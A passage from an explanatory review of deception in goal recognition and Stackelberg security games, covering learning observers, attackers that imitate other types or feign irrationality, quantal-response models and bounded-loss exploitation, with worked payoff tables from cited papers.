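Cao and colleagues tested this kind of learning on a larger scale. Their observer is a neural network that takes an agent's successive positions as input and outputs a probability for each of five candidate goals. They first trained it on shortest paths, so it started as a naive observer. In each of 400 episodes with the same agent, the network predicted the goal from the first 40% to 60% of the path. After each episode, they updated it using the whole path and the true goal. They used grids of 49 by 49 and 100 by 100 cells with large obstacles, and repeated the experiment 100 times.

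Liu and colleagues' ambiguity agent did well at first, when the observer had little experience of deceptive paths. But the agent kept taking much the same routes, and the observer learned where they led. By the last episode, the observer recognised the real goal early in the journey. Even when an agent revised its route after every episode, its goal became steadily easier to recognise, because the observer had already changed by the time the agent adapted to it.

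A pursuit test showed that better predictions also led to better decisions. A "pirate" chased the agent by heading for the goal the observer considered most likely. Cao and colleagues ran 100 trials with agents and observers taken from episodes 50, 200 and 400. The pirate caught every kind of agent more often as the observer gained experience.

They also built a planner that anticipates how the observer will update its model. It stayed deceptive for longer than the other planners and the pirate caught it least often, though its paths were slightly longer. So an observer can learn to see through a fixed deceptive strategy, but a deceiver that plans for this can slow the learning considerably.

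The observer's progress is harder to interpret because it's unclear how often the true goal changed. Cao and colleagues write that they drew it at random before each episode, but also that they picked a start and goal at the beginning of each experiment. If the goal stayed the same for 400 episodes, the observer could have improved by learning that goal, without learning anything about deception.

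### When the observer never finds out the real goal

The observer in this experiment always learns the deceiver's real goal afterwards. That assumption is reasonable for a cash truck, which anyone can see arriving at a bank, but less so for an intruder who runs away when a guard appears, since the guard may never know which room the intruder wanted. The pursuit test avoids this problem because neither side learns during it.

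An observer on the street grid who doesn't learn the agents' true goals can still count how many walk west. If it knows that half of all agents are bound for A and sees 75% walk west, it can infer that half of the B-bound agents feint. If it doesn't know the prior, the same count could mean that three-quarters of agents are bound for A and nobody feints. The correct belief in A after a walk west is 0.67 in the first case and 1 in the second, and the observer can't distinguish the two cases by counting more agents.

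An observer that records its own best guess as the true goal does even worse. If every agent heading for B feints toward A, the observer records A as the goal each time and becomes more confident that the next agent to make the same feint is heading for A.

The experiment also favours the deceiver by giving it, after each episode, the probability that the observer assigned to each goal. A real deceiver would usually see only what the observer did, such as where it sent a patrol, and would have to guess the probabilities.

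### Lying to change what the defender learns

On the street grid, a feint is useful during the journey itself. An attacker who expects to meet the defender again can also use deception to influence how the defender protects itself in future.

Researchers have studied this question in Stackelberg security games, where the best patrol to commit to depends on what the attacker values. The defender can try to learn those values from past attacks. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* uses the example of a poacher and two conservation areas to show how this can go wrong. The defender can patrol only one area at a time. The poacher is equally likely to be type A or type B, depending on black-market prices. The defender knows both types' payoffs but not which type it is facing.

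| Area patrolled | Area attacked | Defender's payoff | Type A's payoff | Type B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.99 | −1 | −1 |

Let p be the probability that the defender patrols area 1. A type A poacher expects 3 − 4p from attacking area 1 and 4p/3 − 1 from attacking area 2. At p = 3/4 both payoffs are zero. The model assumes that an indifferent poacher attacks the area the defender prefers, because the defender can usually make that area strictly better for the poacher by changing p very slightly. The poacher therefore attacks area 1, and the defender's expected payoff is 0.5, the best possible against type A. Against type B the best patrol is p = 1/2, which gives the defender 0.

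The defender can find out which type it faces by setting p = 3/5 and observing which area the poacher attacks. Type A then does better in area 1 (0.6 against −0.2) and type B does better in area 2 (0.2 against −0.2), so a single attack reveals the type if the poacher is honest.

But a type A poacher can attack area 2 during the test and pass for type B. The defender then switches to p = 1/2, and the poacher attacks area 1 for an expected payoff of 3 − 2 = 1, instead of the 0 it would get by being honest. Type B gains nothing by pretending to be type A, since attacking area 1 when p is 3/4 would give it −0.5. Every poacher now looks like type B, so the defender can't use the test to tell the types apart.

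### Policies that allow for imitation

To remedy this, the defender can decide in advance how to respond to each type the attacker might appear to be, knowing that the attacker will choose which type to imitate. For each apparent type, this plan, called a policy, specifies a patrol and the target that type will attack in response.

In the poacher example, the defender keeps p = 3/4 for type A. For type B, it patrols area 1 very slightly more than half the time, so a type B poacher now prefers area 2. To keep imitating type B, a type A poacher must now attack area 2, where it expects 2/3 − 1 = −1/3, so it does better to be honest and get 0.

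| Defender's approach | Payoff against type A | Payoff against type B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns the type from honest poachers | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Learns the type, but type A imitates type B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses the best single patrol for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses a policy that allows for imitation | 0.5 | −0.005 | 0.2475 |

The defender gives up 0.005 against type B and recovers almost everything that the lie would have cost it.

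However, the remedy works only if the poacher has to keep imitating type B until the end. If a type A poacher could stop imitating type B once the defender had settled on p = 1/2, it would attack area 1 and get 1. The defender's average would then fall to −0.0025, slightly below its average with the single patrol. The paper leaves such attackers to future work.

A policy that makes honesty the best choice for every type always exists, because the defender can respond to all types with the same patrol, which leaves nothing to gain by lying. The best honest policy is therefore at least as good as the best single patrol. Finding the best policy is harder. In general Stackelberg games with many types, even computing a good approximation is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large problem. The problem becomes a linear program if the defender requires honesty and can also randomise over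 which patrol and target it assigns to an apparent type. In another poacher example with three types, this extra randomness raises the defender's average from at most 1/3 to 2/3.

Imitation doesn't always harm the defender. In simulations with randomly generated payoffs, a defender that trusted everyone usually did almost as well as it would have against honest opponents, because some lies happened to help it. The losses grew with the number of types and were clearest when some types had interests more opposed to the defender's than others. Real attackers are probably closer to these harder cases than to opponents with random payoffs.

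### Attackers that can imitate anyone

A type A poacher can imitate only type B, but Nguyen and Xu (2019), in *Imitative Attacker Deception in Stackelberg Security Games*, consider an attacker that can pretend to have any payoffs. They prove that, whatever the attacker's true payoffs are, its best lie leads the defender to play its maximin strategy, the patrol with the highest guaranteed payoff.

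The example has one guard and three targets. Each pair of numbers gives the payoff if the guard is at the target, then the payoff if not.

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender's payoffs | 1, −3 | 3, −2 | 1, 0 |
| Attacker's true payoffs | −3, 2 | −1, 1 | −1, 1 |
| Chance of a guard if the attacker is honest | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Chance of a guard after the best lie | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

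The attacker hits target 3 whether it is honest or lies. If it is honest, each side's expected payoff is 1/3. The lie draws the guard away from target 3, which raises the attacker's payoff to 1 and lowers the defender's to 0. An unguarded target 1 would be worth even more to the attacker, but no lie can leave it unguarded, because a defender that expected an attack there would gain by moving some protection to it.

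In *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019) conclude, like Nguyen and Xu, that manipulation normally leads a learning defender to the maximin strategy. This makes the learning pointless, because the maximin strategy depends only on the defender's own payoffs, and the defender could have calculated it without observing any attacks. They propose policies as a remedy for security games too. They found a way to compute the best policy in polynomial time, and a rougher method for defenders who know nothing about the attacker's possible payoffs.

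If the game is zero-sum, the attacker has no reason to lie about its payoffs, because the best defence against its true payoffs is already the maximin strategy. The two-goal path game is also zero-sum but still rewards deception, because the defender's own payoff depends on which goal is real, and the defender doesn't know which one is. In Nguyen and Xu's game, the defender knows exactly what it would lose at each target and is unsure only about the attacker's preferences.

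### Pretending to be irrational

An attacker can also fake its degree of rationality. *Decoding the Imitation Security Game* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2020) studies a defender that estimates how consistently an attacker chooses the targets with the highest expected payoffs. This estimate plays the same role as β in Fisac and colleagues' recogniser, and a value of zero means that the attacker picks targets at random.

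In their example, the defender can protect one of two targets. The table gives the defender's payoff first and the attacker's second.

| | Attack on target 1 | Attack on target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defender protects target 1 | 10, 1 | −100, 0 |
| Defender protects target 2 | −20, 10 | 1, −1 |

Against a rational attacker, the defender protects target 1 and the attacker attacks it anyway, so the defender gets 10 and the attacker gets 1. If the attacker instead chooses at random while the defender is learning, the defender concludes that the attacker is irrational. Protecting target 1 would then average −45 for the defender, because half the attacks would hit target 2. The defender therefore protects target 2 and averages −9.5, while the attacker averages 4.5. Lowering confidence when behaviour makes little sense is reasonable against an honest but erratic agent, but here it benefits the attacker.

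The defender can again counter this by committing to a response for each thing it might learn. In this example, it could commit to protecting target 1 even if the attacks look random. Choosing at random would then give the attacker an average of only 0.5, so a rational attacker would go back to attacking target 1, and the defender would get 10.

This commitment hurts the defender against attackers who really are random. If a share r of attackers are random, the defender averages 10 − 55r by ignoring apparent randomness and −9.5 by believing it, because rational attackers then copy the random ones. Ignoring it is better when r is below about 35%. The defender can't learn r from past attacks alone, because the two kinds of attacker behave identically.

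### Repeated play

In the cases discussed so far, the defender learns first and acts afterwards. In practice, defenders often do both at once. Wildlife rangers, for example, update their patrols as they find new snares, and each new patrol affects the poachers' next attacks.

Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deception in Finitely Repeated Security Games*, computed perfect Bayesian Nash equilibria for short games of this kind, where the attacker has a hidden type and the defender updates its beliefs after every attack. They compared three situations in 220 random games with two types, five targets and three rounds. In the first, the attacker always made the attack with the best immediate payoff, and the defender assumed so. In the second, the defender made the same assumption but the attacker was willing to lie, and the defender lost heavily. In the third, the defender knew that the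 attacker might lie and avoided most of that loss. The defender used the same learning rule throughout, so the improvement came entirely from a better model of why attackers choose their targets.

The attackers lied most when the defender started out unsure of their type, since a defender who is nearly certain is hard to sway. They also lied more when there were more targets, and less when the defender had enough guards to protect most of them. These patterns come from very short games, and finding an equilibrium took more than 24 minutes even with three rounds and five targets.

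Nguyen, Wang and colleagues prove that, in one case, some equilibrium has the attacker behaving honestly throughout. In this case there are two targets, two attacker types and one guard, and the defender announces a definite patrol in each round. Successful attacks and successful defences must also have positive payoffs, and failures negative ones. The poacher example meets these conditions. In such an equilibrium, the defender can't test the poacher once and then trust the result, because type A would then have a reason to lie.

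A defender that retrains often still needs to consider the attacker's incentives. Nguyen and Sinha (2022), in *The Art of Manipulation*, model a defender that relearns the attacker's behaviour at every step from all the attacks so far. A far-sighted attacker that accepts some early losses still gains substantially overall, even if it is wrong about how the defender learns.

Some methods can achieve good results without any model of the attacker. *Lightweight No-Regret Online Learning in Repeated Stackelberg Security Games* (Chen, Ji and Han, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm for facing an unknown sequence of attackers. "No regret" means that, over time, the defender's average payoff comes close to what the best single strategy, chosen with hindsight, would have earned. This guarantee takes the attackers' behaviour as given. If every type A poacher imitates type B, the best single patrol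 in hindsight is p = 1/2, with an average payoff of 0. A defender could reach that average, and so have no regret, but still miss the 0.2475 available from a policy that makes lying unprofitable.

Another approach is to correct the data. *Countering Attacker Data Manipulation in Security Games* (Butler, Nguyen and Sinha, 2021) presents a technique for estimating an attacker's true behaviour from its manipulated attacks. Any such correction has to assume something about what the attacker hopes to gain, since an honest attacker with different preferences could have produced the same data.

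### Making the lie cost more than it earns

In the poacher example, lying lowers the poacher's payoff during the defender's test, a loss that the basic model leaves out. While the defender tests at p = 3/5, a type A poacher that attacks area 2 gets −0.2 instead of 0.6, so it loses 0.8 per attack. Once the defender has switched to p = 1/2, the poacher gains 1 per attack. If the test lasts one week, these gains make up for the loss by the end of the following week.

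The defender can change this by testing for longer, for example by testing for 30 weeks and using the result for 20. Type A would then lose 24 by lying and gain only 20, so it does better to be honest. The defender averages about zero during the test, no worse than with the single patrol, and 0.25 afterwards. Unlike the earlier policy, this works even if the poacher can drop its pretence as soon as the test ends. But if the defender used the result for 40 weeks, type A would again gain more by lying than it lost.

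To choose these numbers, the defender has to know what each type gains from each area, how much it cares about later weeks, and whether the same poacher will come back. If a different poacher came every week and they didn't cooperate, none of them would have a reason to give up 0.8 to benefit the next, and a short test would be enough. A gang that shared its profits would behave like a single returning poacher, although the defender might not know its members were connected.

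## Can the observer tell deception from error?

An agent bound for goal B on the street grid may start by walking two blocks west because it is feinting towards A, has taken a wrong turn, or wants to pass a shop on the way. The observer sees the same steps in each case but should respond differently. It can exploit an agent that keeps making mistakes, but an agent that only pretends to make them may be setting a trap.

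The survey *(Ir)rationality in AI* warns that deceptive and irrational agents can be very hard to tell apart, and that a mistake has especially serious consequences if the agent is deceptive.

### How much an erratic path proves

Suppose that 1 agent in 100 is a deceiver, and that 90% of deceivers and 10% of honest agents take erratic paths. Among 10,000 agents, the numbers would be:

| | Agents | Erratic paths |
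|---|---|---|
| Deceivers | 100 | 90 |
| Honest agents | 9,900 | 990 |

Only 90 of the 1,080 erratic paths, or about 8%, come from deceivers. If 1 agent in 10 were a deceiver, the share would be 50%. The same detour is therefore much more likely to be deceptive near a military convoy, where deceivers are more common, than in an airport.

A guard may still have good reason to search someone who is probably honest. Searching someone who took an erratic path is worthwhile if missing a deceiver would do more than 11 times as much harm as searching an honest person.

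Watching the same agent again helps if each journey is independent evidence. A second erratic path would then raise the probability of deceit to 45%, and a third to 88%. But someone with a bad knee or a favourite park may take the same detour every day, and in that case the later journeys add almost no evidence.

The assumption that 90% of deceivers look erratic is also generous. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *Generation of Suspicious Behaviour*, point out that almost any behaviour may later prove to have been deceptive. They showed 30 people videos of agents that might be heading for a dangerous goal, and asked them to press a button when they became suspicious. One agent loitered near the goal. Another repeatedly went half the remaining distance to the goal, then walked purposefully to an unrelated spot. Loitering stayed suspicious for longest, while deceptive paths often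 delayed suspicion even when the agent came close to the goal. If deceivers looked erratic no more often than honest agents, seeing an erratic path would leave the probability of deceit at 1%.

The four responses to deception handle this uncertainty differently. An observer that uses the rationality measure becomes less confident whatever the cause of the detour. A designer who allows for extra steps covers both lost visitors and deceivers. Hypergames add another possible cause, which is that the agent misunderstands the game itself. An active observer can try a test, such as putting up a sign that points to B. A lost agent would probably turn round. A deceiver could turn round too, but would have to give up its feint.

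### A strategy that needs no diagnosis

Game theorists suggest instead that the observer may not need to know why the agent took a detour. *Student of Games* (2021), which presents a learning algorithm for games with and without hidden information, gives the standard result. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player at least the value of the game on average, even against an opponent that responds perfectly. If the opponent makes mistakes, the player's average payoff can rise but can't fall below that value.

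On the street grid, where A is the more likely goal, an agent heading for B finds 5 units of resources at B if it walks north and then east, but 7 if it first goes two blocks west. A defender playing the equilibrium strategy gets the extra 2 units whether the agent went west to deceive or by mistake.

The drawback is that the defender does not try to exploit mistakes. A defender that expected the detour would get 14 units instead of 7.

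The guarantee also depends on having the right model. In the earlier warehouse example, the defender guards warehouse 1 two-thirds of the time, which limits its expected loss to 2. If the goods in warehouse 2 were worth 6 to both sides instead of 3, an attacker could take 4 on average by going there. The guarantee also fails if the agent's real goal is missing from the list of candidates.

The guarantee also doesn't carry over to games that aren't zero-sum. In the previous section's example of an attacker that pretends to be irrational, a defender that protects target 1 gains 10 against a rational attacker but loses 100 if the attacker chooses target 2 by mistake. *Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) proposes a compromise for such games: a player assumes that its opponent will usually act rationally but will sometimes do whatever hurts the player most. The defender should then keep protecting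 target 1 if it thinks the chance of the harmful choice is below about 23%. Above that, it should protect target 1 only 16% of the time, which limits its loss to about 15 on average, whatever the attacker does.

### Opponents that usually choose well

To exploit mistakes, the defender needs a model of them. The most common is quantal response, in which better actions are more likely but not certain. Milec, Černý and colleagues (2020), in *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games*, give the usual formula:

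probability of an action = e^(λ × its expected payoff) / Σ over all actions e^(λ × expected payoff)

The parameter λ measures how rational the player is. Suppose one action is worth 2 and another is worth 1. When λ is 0, the player chooses each action half the time. The player picks the better action with probability 0.73 when λ is 1, and 0.99 when λ is 5. As λ grows without limit, that probability approaches 1.

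The formula has the same form as the one goal recognisers use with β. In a security game, though, the payoffs depend on the defence, so the attacker's mistakes change when the defender moves its guards. The table shows the defender's expected loss in the warehouse game against three kinds of attacker.

| Share of time the guard is at warehouse 1 | Attacker chooses at random (λ = 0) | Quantal attacker (λ = 1) | Perfectly rational attacker |
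|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 (equilibrium) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 1.95 | 1.97 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.86 | 3 |

With the equilibrium defence, the defender loses 2 against all three attackers, so it does not need to tell them apart. If it knew that the attacker chose at random, it could reduce its loss to 1.5 by always guarding warehouse 1. But an attacker that had only pretended to choose at random could then take 3 from warehouse 2. Raising the probability of guarding warehouse 1 slightly, to 0.7, reduces the loss by about 0.03 against the quantal attacker but increases it by 0.1 against the rational one. The change is worthwhile only if fewer than about 22% of attackers are rational.

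Milec and colleagues measured the same trade-off in Goofspiel, a card game with almost 100 million possible histories. Against a quantal opponent, a near-equilibrium strategy won 1.19 more than the value of the game, profiting from the opponent's mistakes without being designed to. A strategy designed to exploit such opponents won 2.41 more than the value of the game. But a perfectly rational opponent could win 3.85 more than the value of the game against the exploiting strategy, and only 0.12 more against the near-equilibrium one.

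### Deception as insurance against misjudging an attacker

A deceiver can also misjudge how rational its target is. *Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) studies a network defender that deceives an attacker by placing a honeypot on one of 8 or 16 devices. The attacker knows the probability that each device has the honeypot, but not which one does, and chooses one device to attack. The game is not zero-sum.

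The defender can choose the probabilities using the standard Stackelberg plan, which assumes a perfectly rational attacker, or a plan that assumes a quantal one. In tests of six assumed values of λ against six true values in each of four games, the quantal plan did better in all 144 cases, including those where the defender's estimate of λ was badly wrong.

The gain comes mainly from how the plans handle ties. A standard plan often leaves several targets equally attractive to the attacker and assumes the attacker will choose the one the defender prefers. A quantal attacker instead chooses among them with equal probability.

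In a zero-sum game this doesn't matter, because when two targets are worth the same to the attacker, the defender loses the same amount whichever is attacked. It matters a lot in the earlier poacher example, where the defender expects a payoff of 0.5 against type A only because it assumes that an indifferent poacher will attack area 1. A quantal poacher would attack each area half the time, and the defender would average about zero. Making area 1 slightly more attractive would hardly change this. With λ at 1, reducing the probability of a patrol there from 0.75 to 0.74 would raise the chance of an attack on area 1 only from 50% to 51%.

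The benefit in Rahman and colleagues' games depended on how much the defender's losses differed between the tied targets. On the 16-device network, with one version of a standard score for software vulnerabilities, the quantal plan improved payoffs of about −77 by 0.03 to 0.49 points. With an older version of the score, the standard plan's predicted payoff was −63.1, but its actual payoff was about −80.

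Rahman and colleagues also report relative gains of 46% to 175% across 25 variations of the game. These percentages are hard to reconcile with the first set of margins, which are all below 1%. Rahman and colleagues call the absolute margins modest and consider the consistency of the advantage the main finding.

They call the quantal plan insurance because it also worked against attackers that didn't follow the quantal formula. The version designed for λ = 2 clearly beat the standard plan against 12 of 18 simulated attackers. It scored 0.12 to 0.24 points lower than the standard plan against four attackers that usually or always chose a single best target, and about the same against the other two.

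The insurance covers honest mistakes better than feigned ones. In the model, there is only one encounter and the attackers don't learn, so they gain nothing by pretending to be less rational than they are.

### Learning how an attacker errs

Defenders with records of past attacks can learn about an attacker's mistakes instead of assuming a value for λ. In *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games*, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2021) trained a neural network to predict how well a defence would do against a particular kind of attacker. They simulated attackers with three kinds of bias, including quantal response, and used 5,000 examples for each of 90 games. The network had no information about which bias the attackers had.

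Defences chosen with the network did better in nearly every comparison than those designed for a perfectly rational attacker. In the largest one-step games with quantal attackers, the defender averaged −0.529 with the network and −0.578 with the standard method. A defender that knew the exact bias averaged −0.526, so the network provided almost all of the possible improvement.

Mistakes can make an attacker's preferences easier to learn. A perfectly rational attacker that faces the same defence every day keeps attacking its best target, which reveals nothing about how it ranks the others. *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (2019) notes that a quantal attacker eventually reveals its whole ranking, because how often it attacks each target reflects that target's value.

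However, these frequencies don't separate carelessness from weak preferences. The formula contains only the product of λ and the payoffs, so an attacker with λ = 1 and options worth 2 and 1 behaves exactly like one with λ = 2 and options worth 1 and 0.5. More data won't help unless the defender already knows λ or the payoffs. *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, 2025), for example, treats λ as given. The leader then chooses moves that make the follower's responses as informative as possible about the follower's costs.

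A defender that only wants to predict attacks can ignore this ambiguity, since the two attackers behave identically. It is still vulnerable to attackers that feign randomness while the defender learns, as described in the previous section. None of Żychowski and Mańdziuk's simulated attackers did this.

### Limiting the cost of being fooled

*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) shows how a player can exploit apparent mistakes while limiting its losses if they turn out to be fake. The player starts with an equilibrium strategy and counts how often its opponent takes each kind of action. When a frequency clearly differs from equilibrium play, the player designs a response that exploits the difference but hedges against a rational opponent. Before using the response, the player calculates how much a perfect opponent could win against it. If that exceeds a fixed limit,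 the player rejects the response and tries a more cautious one.

Hedging can reduce risk much more than it reduces winnings. Against one opponent in Leduc hold'em, a small version of poker, a hedged response won 46% of what full exploitation would have won, with 6% of the exposure to a perfect opponent. That calculation assumed an exact model of the exploited opponent's mistakes.

When the player had to learn its opponents' mistakes during 800 hands, by the end it was winning an average, across 24 opponents, of 0.209 chips per hand above the equilibrium value. A player that knew each opponent's strategy from the start could have won 1.169. The budget limited the possible loss to 0.15 chips per hand.

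Li and Huang also tested the player against an opponent that made mistakes until the player began to exploit them, then switched to the best possible counter-strategy. The player lost an average of 0.009 chips per hand, compared with 1.25 for a version without a budget. It didn't have to recognise the trick, because the budget already limited its losses. The player must calculate the worst case exactly, which is feasible in small games like these but much harder in large ones.

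It also needs a lot of evidence. If an opponent takes an action 28% of the time when equilibrium play would call for 10%, the player needs about 1,000 relevant observations to confirm the difference. Among 12 opponents whose mistakes were spread thinly over many decisions, the player began to exploit only one within 800 hands, and seven within 5,000. A guard who meets a few intruders a year would never collect that much evidence, so under this method the guard would keep playing the equilibrium strategy.
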